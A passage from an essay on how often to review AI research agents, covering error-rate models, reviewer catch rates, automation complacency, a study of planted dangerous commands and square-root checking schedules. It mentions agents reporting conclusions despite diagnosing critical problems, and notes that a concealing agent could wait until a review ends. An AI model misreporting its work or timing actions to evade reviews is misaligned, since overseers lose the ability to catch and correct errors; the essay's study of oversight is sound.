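In the February essay, Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis of METR's data had found that the Weibull curve implied a falling rate for every model, and he concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has run without failing. The constant-rate formula, exp(−λt), would then overstate the risk of long runs and understate that of short ones.

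However, the overall rate can fall even if no agent gets better. Suppose half of a team's runs are on hard projects, with a constant rate of 0.2 errors per hour, and half are on easy ones, with a constant rate of 0.02. The average rate at the start is 0.11. After ten hours, 14% of the hard runs and 82% of the easy ones are still free of errors. Most of the error-free runs are now easy ones, so the average rate among them is only about 0.046.

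Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't rule out a rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a three-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a six-hour task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the rate falls during a task, the two short runs should both succeed less often than the long run does, because each includes the early period when the rate is highest. If the rate rises, they should both succeed more often. The comparison assumes that runs are independent, that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, and that a six-hour task begins like a three-hour one.

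Applied to METR's published runs, the test found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model, though the rate could still be falling. For five leading models in the first of two data releases, the test pointed to a rising rate, but in the second release that result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. An apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty for AI barely changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes but climbs steadily beyond that.

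A constant rate is therefore still a reasonable place to start, mostly because the evidence for anything else is weak.

### How one error spreads

exp(−λt) gives the chance that a run has no errors, but not how much damage an error does. In research an early error often stays in the work, and later steps build on it. For example, once the deception run has a bad grading rule, every comparison, chart and conclusion that uses the grades is wrong too.

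Suppose a run has 200 steps, each step has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error, and each step depends on all earlier ones. Step k is sound only if the agent has made no error up to and including that step, which has a probability of 0.995ᵏ. The expected number of unsound steps is therefore the sum of 1 − 0.995ᵏ over all 200 steps, or about 74, although the agent introduces only one error on average.

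If someone checks every 20th step, finds every error and repairs everything built on it, each block of 20 steps starts without errors. The same sum for one block comes to about 1.02, so ten blocks have about 10 faulty steps in total. Checking every 40th step instead gives about 19 faulty steps. While errors are rare, the number of faulty steps in a block grows roughly with the square of its length, because a longer block has more chances for an error and more later steps that an error can affect.

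Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set out the general version of this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a program learns to imitate an expert over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and makes mistakes at rate ε in situations the expert would encounter. One mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The only guarantee is that its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

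The bound improves to uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task, under two conditions. The error rate ε must be measured in situations that the program itself gets into, and a single mistake must add no more than u to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u also grows in proportion to the length of the task, the bound becomes quadratic again.

In the 200-step run, the bound T²ε is 200 faulty steps, which is uninformative because it equals the length of the run. With perfect checks every 20 steps, no error can affect more than 20 steps, so u is 20 and the bound falls to 20 faulty steps, about twice the actual number. The parallel is loose, since a research agent isn't imitating its reviewer. Still, the first condition is a useful warning for anyone who estimates an error rate from short tests in which the agent always starts with correct work.

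The figure of 74 is high partly because it assumes that the agent never repairs anything. With no outside checks, if an agent whose run contained an error had a 5% chance at each step of noticing and fixing everything, about 17 steps would rest on an error. How well agents recover therefore matters a lot, and noticing a problem isn't enough, since Fei and colleagues found that agents often diagnosed a critical problem and reported the conclusion anyway. Some parts of a real run may also be independent of each other, so an error in one of them would do less damage than this calculation assumes.

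### Errors that lead to more errors

An error may also make the next one more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out long tasks when given the plan and all the knowledge they need. Models made more mistakes when their context (the text they were working from) contained their own earlier mistakes. Context length alone didn't explain this, and larger models were also affected.

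"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were much less affected. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as absent in the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

If an agent does behave this way, a constant rate can still describe the time to its first error, and 55% of 12-hour runs would still have no errors. The other runs would have more errors on average. If the error rate in the deception run tripled after the first error, the average number of errors per run would rise from 0.6 to about 0.9, and all of the additional errors would occur in runs that already had one.

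Thinking models may avoid most of this, but they can still build on a bad result they saved to a file hours earlier. Yan and colleagues also found that, in recorded agent runs, recent incidents helped predict the next one, so errors may cluster for other reasons.

### Agents that look at the data first

Some agents seem to make fewer errors because of how they work. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, used a cohort study, a method from medicine in which researchers follow a group over time and record its habits and outcomes. They followed 106 agents, built on nine models, through the same 20 data-analysis tasks and recorded whether each agent looked at the data before choosing how to analyse it, for instance by confirming that body mass index values were in valid units. This habit is narrower than reviewing one's own finished work.

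Agents checked the data in 76% of tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30%. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks did better on the next one. After adjusting for the model and the task, the odds of a wrong answer were 0.82 times as high for each standard deviation of extra checking (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98), which corresponds to an error rate of about 26% instead of 30%.

This doesn't show that checking prevents errors, because nobody assigned the agents to check or not. Whatever made an agent careful about its data may also have made it careful about the analysis, and adjusting for model and task can't remove differences between agents that share a model. Jiang and Colditz warn about such unmeasured causes. The interval also comes close to 1, which would mean no association. Over the 20 tasks, checking became less common (83% of the first ten tasks, 68% of the last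 ten) while wrong answers became slightly rarer. Other changes could have hidden a benefit from checking, but the trend doesn't support a large one.

Even if the effect is real, it is modest. Jiang and Colditz estimate that if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter, there would have been about 7% fewer wrong answers, with an interval from 0% to 14%. They did not tell agents to check because they wanted to study habits that arise without instruction. A supervisor, however, has reason to tell agents to check, since doing so is easy. A team could test whether the instruction helps by including it in a random half of its runs.

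### Estimating λ from a team's own logs

The basic estimate of the error rate, λ, is the number of consequential errors divided by the hours of agent work. If a team reviews 20 past runs of 12 hours each and finds six such errors, λ is 6/240 = 0.025 per hour, or one error per 40 hours. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and a 95% interval runs from about one error per 110 hours to one per 18 hours.

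The bigger problem is errors that nobody found. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the consequential errors in a run that they find. If it was 50% in these reviews, the runs contained about 12 errors and λ is 0.05. The uncorrected estimate would lead the team to expect 74% of its 12-hour runs to be clean, when the true figure is 55%.

Finding no errors in 240 hours is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about one error per 80 hours, or one per 40 hours if reviewers catch only half of the errors.

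Several habits make the estimate better:

- Record when the agent made an error, which may be long before anyone found it. A bad grading rule from the second hour belongs to the second hour, even if it came to light in the twelfth.
- Leave out time the agent spent waiting, or count decisions instead of hours. Otherwise a long training job will make the agent look more reliable than it is.
- To estimate the rate of first errors, divide the number of runs that had an error by the total hours worked before each run's first error, counting clean runs in full. Later errors, which the first may have caused, then don't affect the result.
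- Repeat some projects several times, to separate bad luck from projects that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

In Jiang and Colditz's data, when two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If every attempt had carried the same 30% risk of error, that would have happened in about 42% of pairs. This suggests that much of the risk depends on the task and the model, so a team should estimate λ separately for each kind of research it does, and estimate it again when it changes models.

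Dividing by the catch rate corrects the total only if that rate applies to the errors the team actually has. Crashes and impossible numbers are easy to find, but a plausible grading rule that nobody questions may never be logged. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training mainly removes the errors reviewers notice. If they are right, the log's bias toward obvious errors could grow as agents improve. To limit this bias, a team can choose a few runs at random and have someone repeat the important judgements without seeing the agent's version. In the deception run, that person would grade a sample of answers by hand before opening the grading script.

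## Measuring what human reviewers catch

The correction for undetected errors depends on the reviewer's catch rate. The deception run used a rate of 50% to make the arithmetic easy. Experiments have measured rates from about 14% to more than 80%, depending on what people review and what else they have to do at the time.

Reviewers miss errors for at least five reasons: they get tired, they come to trust a system that is usually right, they lose the skills they need, errors are rare, and the records are too long to read. These causes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. A break will help a tired reviewer, for example, but not one who has forgotten how to write a grading script.

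### Tired attention and rare errors

People who watch for something over a long period notice less as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Drivers who spent 40 minutes monitoring a simulated, partly automated car spotted fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when there was more to watch. They also reported stress and a high workload, although the car was doing most of the driving. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people even in theory. Asking someone to watch a 12-hour run live is therefore a poor plan, however motivated they are.

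Separate short reviews are less tiring, but most of them will contain nothing to find. At one error per 20 hours, about 5% of hourly reviews in the deception run will cover work with a new error. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly suspects 10% of sound work. In 1,000 hourly reviews, they will raise about 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of their alarms will be false. A sensible reviewer will start to demand more evidence before stopping a run, and will then miss more errors.

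If the same reviewer checked every three hours instead, about 14% of reviews would cover a new error, and fewer than half of the alarms would be false. Shortening the check interval can therefore lower the catch rate of each review, even if the reviewer never gets tired.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes justify. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had briefly reported a similar experiment.

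In the 1992 account, 24 adults did three tasks at once in a flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and the computer missed some of them. When it did, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

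For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group, and 9 for the other half. For a second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. In each of the next 11, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no malfunctions. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up.

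The 1993 paper reports two experiments with 40 people in total, in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied, so having other work to do seems to be necessary for the effect. A person who supervises a research agent while doing their own research has plenty of other work, and an agent whose reports always look equally competent gives them little reason to stop and check.

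Detection was about the same whether the computer missed two malfunctions per ten-minute block or seven, which suggests that rarity does not explain the result. But there were probably only about six people at each constant reliability level, so a difference could easily have gone undetected, and other experiments found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable. Two misses in ten minutes is also far more frequent than one error in 20 hours.

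The effect does not always appear. In a simulated air traffic control task, a computer aid that occasionally failed did not make people worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft, possibly because watching the display was all they had to do. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency, where it does appear, affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not raise it, so telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

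### When sparse checking is reasonable

The people in the constant group may not have been careless. The experimenters had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but had also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling such behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it optimally. On this argument, people are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal, and missing a failure does not show that they did.

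In the flight simulation, malfunctions had to be caught within ten seconds. Someone who never misread a gauge but checked only every 20 seconds would catch about half of the malfunctions that the computer missed. Checking every ten seconds would catch nearly all of them but take twice as much time away from the joystick. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed malfunction does compared with poor steering.

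*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal rate of this kind and compares it with earlier experimental data. In the model, the best way to divide attention doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, which is consistent with their doing something wrong. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The low detection rates are real, but complacency is a less certain explanation than the title of the 1993 paper suggests.

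A team planning its reviews needs to know the catch rate, regardless of why reviewers miss errors, because the rate determines how many errors get through. The reason matters when the team tries to raise the rate. If reviewers check less than they should, the team can change their habits or incentives. If they already divide their time well and still miss too much, the team needs more reviewer time or better automatic checks.

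### More automation and harder recovery

After a reviewer catches an error, somebody often has to take over the work. In 2014, four human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to relate performance to the degree of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved (0.51), but people did worse when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). They also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing (−0.29). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, comparing the larger drop in performance under heavier automation to the longer fall of a taller tree.

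Performance after a breakdown seemed to drop much more when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Research agents go well beyond analysing information and choose their own actions.

The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and people who co-wrote the meta-analysis had run both. Of the nine experiments that measured it at any degree of automation, five found a decline. The meta-analysis also recorded each comparison only as significant or not, so its correlations show how consistent the pattern is, not how large the losses are. In most of the experiments, the participants were students.

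Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in realistic work and did not find it. They accept the meta-analysis's selection of experiments as reasonable, but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody could deduce from their parts.

It is hard to say how much weight Jamieson and Skraaning's result deserves here. Realistic studies need skilled professionals, who are scarce, so the studies may be small and miss a real effect. However, supervising a research agent is at least as complex as the work Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind, and very unlike a student using a simulator for an hour. The trade-off is plausible for research agents, but its size is too uncertain to rely on. It also concerns taking over a task more than spotting an error in one, so it applies best to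 a supervisor who has to repair a grading script that the agent wrote and the supervisor has never read.

### One dangerous command among many

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people review an agent's individual actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

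Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness, habit or growing trust in the agent could explain the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Requiring approval from both a human reviewer and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. If the misses had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of them, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. A team cannot assume that two reviewers will miss different commands.

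Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells the agent and published the study to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the classifier. The comparison also favoured the classifier in some ways. The classifier's only job is to look for dangerous commands, whereas the testers were trying to finish coding tasks on projects that weren't their own, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands either side refused in the study, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

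Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain fully. If people were three times as careful with their own code, they would still miss about 59% of the dangerous commands. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

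Approval rates don't show how many bad commands or plans reviewers let through. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. Users reject plans much more often (39%), which may mean that they read plans more closely. It may also mean that plans give them more to disagree with, since someone can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. The study with planted commands can measure how many bad commands got through, because Anthropic knew exactly which prompts the testers should have refused.

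Its 13.6% might be too high or too low for research claims. Wrong claims should be harder to catch than dangerous commands. A dangerous command is visible in a single line, but a reviewer would notice the bad grading rule in the deception run only if they opened the script and knew how the team wanted to treat refusals. On the other hand, someone reading a report at the end of a run is there to judge it and may catch more than the testers, who were interrupted by each prompt while doing something else. The classifier's 89% does not apply to research claims, because the classifier is not meant to detect problems like a bad grading rule.

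### Records too long to read

A closer comparison for research claims is a person checking an answer that an agent took many steps to reach. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this at Microsoft. Each had 12 participants from a large technology firm, who used or reviewed an agent that browses the web. The agent's record listed every action, with explanations and screenshots.

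In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and found the records long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of the attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The deception run went wrong in a similar way when the agent quietly settled a question its instructions had left open.

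The second study tested three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly. A research report with a sensible methods section could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

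For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it. We can work out where the difference came from using the published averages.

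| | Ordinary record | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Reviewers caught 54% of the errors with either display. They found errors faster with the new one, and its small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

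The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have used that doubt to decide which results to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident either way, so their doubts no longer helped to identify wrong answers. The display itself may have caused this, because it marked each requirement as met or unmet according to the agent's own account, and a false claim in the record would appear as a green tick.

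These results are uncertain because each display had only 24 wrong answers. The 95% interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also repeat the agent's searches, and several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday use. A reviewer with less time or patience would probably catch less than 54% of the wrong answers.

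The difference between 54% and Anthropic's 13.6% probably has a lot to do with the question people were answering. Microsoft's participants had to decide whether a result was correct and could expect a fair number of wrong ones, while Anthropic's testers had to decide whether to let the agent continue. The deception run averaged 0.6 consequential errors. A single final review would leave about 0.28 of those errors at the higher rate, compared with about 0.52 at the lower rate. A team could easily ask its reviewers "Is this grade right?" instead of "May the agent continue?"

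### Skills that fade with use

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer's ability, held fixed so far in this section, declines because supervising an AI agent erodes the skills that supervision needs. People learn how grading scripts go wrong by writing them. Someone who only approves them gets less of that practice, and a newcomer who starts as an approver may never learn it. The paper traces the idea to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

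Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers use human approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired or out-of-practice reviewer may approve a confident summary without checking it. Training would then favour confident summaries, which are even easier to approve unchecked. This resembles the argument from Bowkis and colleagues that training leaves in place the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers also get worse, the share of errors they miss will grow for a second reason.

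Most of the evidence for declining skill comes from people who use AI, not people who supervise agents. A study in several medical centres suggests that doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies were at risk of losing some of their own skill. This is probably the closest parallel to supervising agents, since finding growths in the bowel also depends on noticing rare abnormalities. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Another study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. People unsurprisingly think less about a task when a machine is helping with it, and the recordings do not show that they would be worse at finding someone else's errors a month later.

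The evidence specific to agents is about the shortcuts reviewers take. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions would have failed in the deception run, where the code ran perfectly and the totals looked normal. But these shortcuts do not show that developers have lost the skill to find errors. They may simply be busy, and could perhaps still find the errors if given an afternoon to look.

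Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while it is working. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but people could still learn to do it. The second is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next model.

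Their practical advice does not depend on the strongest version of the argument. They recommend, among other things, that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and that no one who benefits from approving a result should review it. In the deception run, the reviewer would ideally be a researcher who still grades some answers by hand and has no stake in whether the team adopts the method.

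A direct test of the claim would be to have one group of researchers supervise agents for several months while another group kept doing the work by hand, and then compare how many planted errors each group caught. If the supervisors caught fewer even when rested and given plenty of time, loss of skill would be the likely cause.

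## Calculating how often to check

A team that knows roughly how often an agent makes errors, and what share of them a reviewer catches, can calculate a sensible interval between checks. Checking more often takes more of the reviewer's time but gives errors less time to do damage. The best interval minimizes the combined loss from time spent reviewing and damage done by errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At that rate, a 200-step research run would need at least 20 reviews, which might be far too many or too few depending on how much harm an error would do. The models below cover mistakes but not deliberate concealment, because an agent with something to hide could wait until a review was over.

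### From cockpit gauges to silent failures

In 1964, Senders proposed a way to calculate how often people should look at an instrument they are monitoring. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) repeated and extended this work for NASA. If an instrument's needle fluctuates at no more than W cycles per second, someone who looks at it at least 2W times per second can reconstruct its whole movement. For example, if the needle's fastest swing up and back takes ten seconds, one look every five seconds is enough. Looking more often adds work without adding information, because each look has a fixed overhead that includes the time it takes to move the eyes.

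Senders and colleagues point out that most operators only want to know whether a reading has left its safe range, so they don't need to reconstruct the needle's movement. Such an operator should look when the probability of a bad reading passes a threshold, which depends on how much effort a look takes and how much harm a bad reading does. A supervisor of a research agent is in much the same position, except that a needle may swing back into range by itself, whereas a bad grading rule usually stays bad until someone fixes it.

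*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) describes a supervisor who samples a process from time to time and resets the controls after each sample. Before taking a sample, the supervisor can estimate how much it is likely to improve the next setting, and can choose the waiting time that gives the best overall result. On this view, even a thorough review is worth nothing if it could not change what anyone does next.

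People don't instinctively choose the best interval between checks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample they took and for inaccuracy. The participants tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. Complacency is the opposite error, so a supervisor's intuition could lead to checking too often or too rarely.

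The closest match to supervising a research agent is maintaining equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a standby generator. A consequential research error also goes unnoticed at first and does damage until someone finds it. Nakagawa (1980) credits Barlow and Proschan with summarising the inspection schedules that minimise expected cost for such equipment. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* describes the standard model, in which each check has a fixed cost and each hour between a failure and its discovery adds a loss.

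### The square-root rule

Let C be the cost of one review, λ the number of consequential errors per hour, L the loss for each hour that an error persists, and k the check interval in hours. Reviews then cost C/k per hour of agent work. An error is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so if reviewers catch everything it persists for k/2 hours on average. Errors therefore cost λLk/2 per hour, and the total is:

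cost per hour = C/k + λLk/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives C/k² = λL/2, so the best interval is:

k* = √(2C/λL)

In the deception run, the agent makes one error per 20 hours, so λ is 0.05 per hour. A review takes 20 minutes, so C is 1/3 if we measure C and L in hours of the reviewer's time. An L of 1 then means that an hour of agent work built on an error is as bad for the team as losing an hour of the reviewer's time.

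| Loss per hour, L | Best interval | Reviews in 12 hours | Cost per hour of agent work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 hours | About 3 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.2 hours | About 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 22 minutes | About 33 | 1.83 |

An L of 10 might fit a run on expensive computers that other projects are waiting for. An L of 100 might fit an agent that is destroying other people's work. At an L of 100, the reviewer would spend 20 minutes out of every 22 reviewing, and an error could still do damage for 11 minutes on average. Periodic checking no longer makes sense then, and it is better to require approval before the few steps that can cause such losses, or to block those steps in software.

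Because of the square root, the inputs don't have to be precise. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%. The team that found six errors in 240 hours of work could say only that the true rate lay between one per 110 hours and one per 18 hours. Its best estimate, one error per 40 hours, gives an interval of 5.2 hours. If the true rate were at either end of the range, using that interval would raise the total cost by 8% to 13%. L is usually the bigger problem, because a team could easily misjudge it by a factor of 100, which would change the interval by a factor of ten.

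A team that can't estimate L can set a limit on risk instead. Nakagawa did this for a standby generator, checking it often enough to keep the probability that it had failed below a chosen bound. In the deception run, a perfect reviewer would have to check every −ln(0.9)/0.05 = 2.1 hours to keep the probability of an undiscovered error below 10%.

C should include everything a review uses up. If the agent waits for the reviewer and its time is worth as much as the reviewer's, C doubles and the best interval becomes about 40% longer.

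Error rates can also differ between stages of a run. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* therefore lets the frequency of checks vary over time. If L stays the same, the best frequency at any moment is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so a stage with four times the error rate should be checked twice as often. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly sets a separate minimum frequency for each part of an agent's workflow. These schedules are based on what the team knows before the run, and what reviewers find during it may be a reason to change them.

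The rule is better for deciding how many reviews to hold than when to hold them. For L = 1, it gives about three reviews of the deception run, as does the plan built from the four questions about each decision. Even spacing would put the reviews at roughly the fourth, eighth and twelfth hours, but the plan puts the first review before the agent starts.

### When reviewers miss errors

The rule so far assumes a perfect reviewer. Now let d be the catch rate. An error waits k/2 hours for its first review, on average, and each time a reviewer misses it, it persists for another k hours. If every review has the same chance of catching it, whatever happened in earlier reviews, the average number of misses is (1 − d)/d. The average time that an error persists is therefore:

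k/2 + k(1 − d)/d = k(1/d − 1/2)

The best interval becomes √(C/(λL(1/d − 1/2))). Here are the results for the deception run with L = 1. The lowest catch rate is the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for dangerous commands.

| Catch rate, d | Best interval | Average time an error persists | Cost per hour of agent work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2.1 hours | 3.2 hours | 0.32 |
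| 13.6% | 1.0 hour | 6.8 hours | 0.68 |

With the worst reviewer, the team reviews almost four times as often, and errors still persist almost four times as long. The actual result is worse because the formula assumes the run never ends. If someone with a 13.6% catch rate reviewed a 12-hour run every hour, about 44% of its errors would remain after the last review. The team might then act on a wrong conclusion, and L wouldn't include the resulting losses because it covers only losses during the run.

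*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that take time and can miss failures. For research, though, the hard part is knowing whether one miss makes the next more likely. Suppose a supervisor replaces each 20-minute review, which catches half of the errors, with a one-minute glance that catches 13.6%. The formula then gives a best interval of 13 minutes, and the expected loss per hour falls from 0.32 to 0.15. The glances look better only because the formula treats each one as an independent chance to find the error. A supervisor who doesn't open the grading script at the first glance probably won't open it at later ones, and so will keep missing any error in it.

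*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects with no visible signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. Repeating a generic check mostly finds the same things.

Suppose reviewers always find the same half of the errors and never the other half. The first review still catches 50%, but later reviews find nothing new. After four reviews, 50% of the errors remain, compared with 6% if misses were independent. Reviewing more often wouldn't help, so the team needs a different kind of check. In the deception run, one review could cover the grading script and another a sample of graded answers, in case an error is visible in only one of them.

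Poor reviewing also limits how much reliability a team can gain by sending more work to people. *READY or Not* (2026) studies business agents that handle some cases and pass the rest to a human. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. No policy that still let the agent handle some cases reached reliability above 77.5%.

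### When frequent reviews are worse reviews

According to the formula, a team with a low catch rate should review more often. That is bad advice if the catch rate is low because reviews are so frequent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also mentions this danger.

Suppose reviewers check the deception run every two hours, and each review catches half of the errors present. An error then persists for 3 hours on average. If the team switches to hourly reviews and the catch rate drops to 25%, reviewers do twice the work, but the average rises to 3.5 hours. Hourly reviews find errors sooner only if the catch rate stays above about 29%.

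Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a version of this conflict. An automatic guard scored 125 agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when it saw only the riskiest 64%. Raising the capacity to 50 cut these figures to 39% and 22%, and raised the best share to review from 64% to 72%.

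These percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers, because Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it. Turan also notes that the main result follows from that assumption. The simulation does show that reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing less, even when each review uses no resources.

A team with a low catch rate can also make each review deeper. At the best interval, the total time lost depends on C(1/d − 1/2), so a review that takes twice as long is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate from 50% to more than 80%. At exactly 80%, the total is the same for 40-minute reviews every 4.2 hours as for 20-minute reviews every 2.1 hours with a 50% catch rate. I expect the deeper reviews to be the better choice in research, because they are more likely to find errors that a quick look never finds.

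### Choosing checkpoints in a list of steps

The square-root rule treats a run as a steady flow of work. If the agent instead has a list of planned steps, a team can calculate which ones to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for this in *When Should Users Check?* after watching eight people use agents for jobs such as booking a trip or editing an image. The participants usually checked whether the result was what they wanted and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

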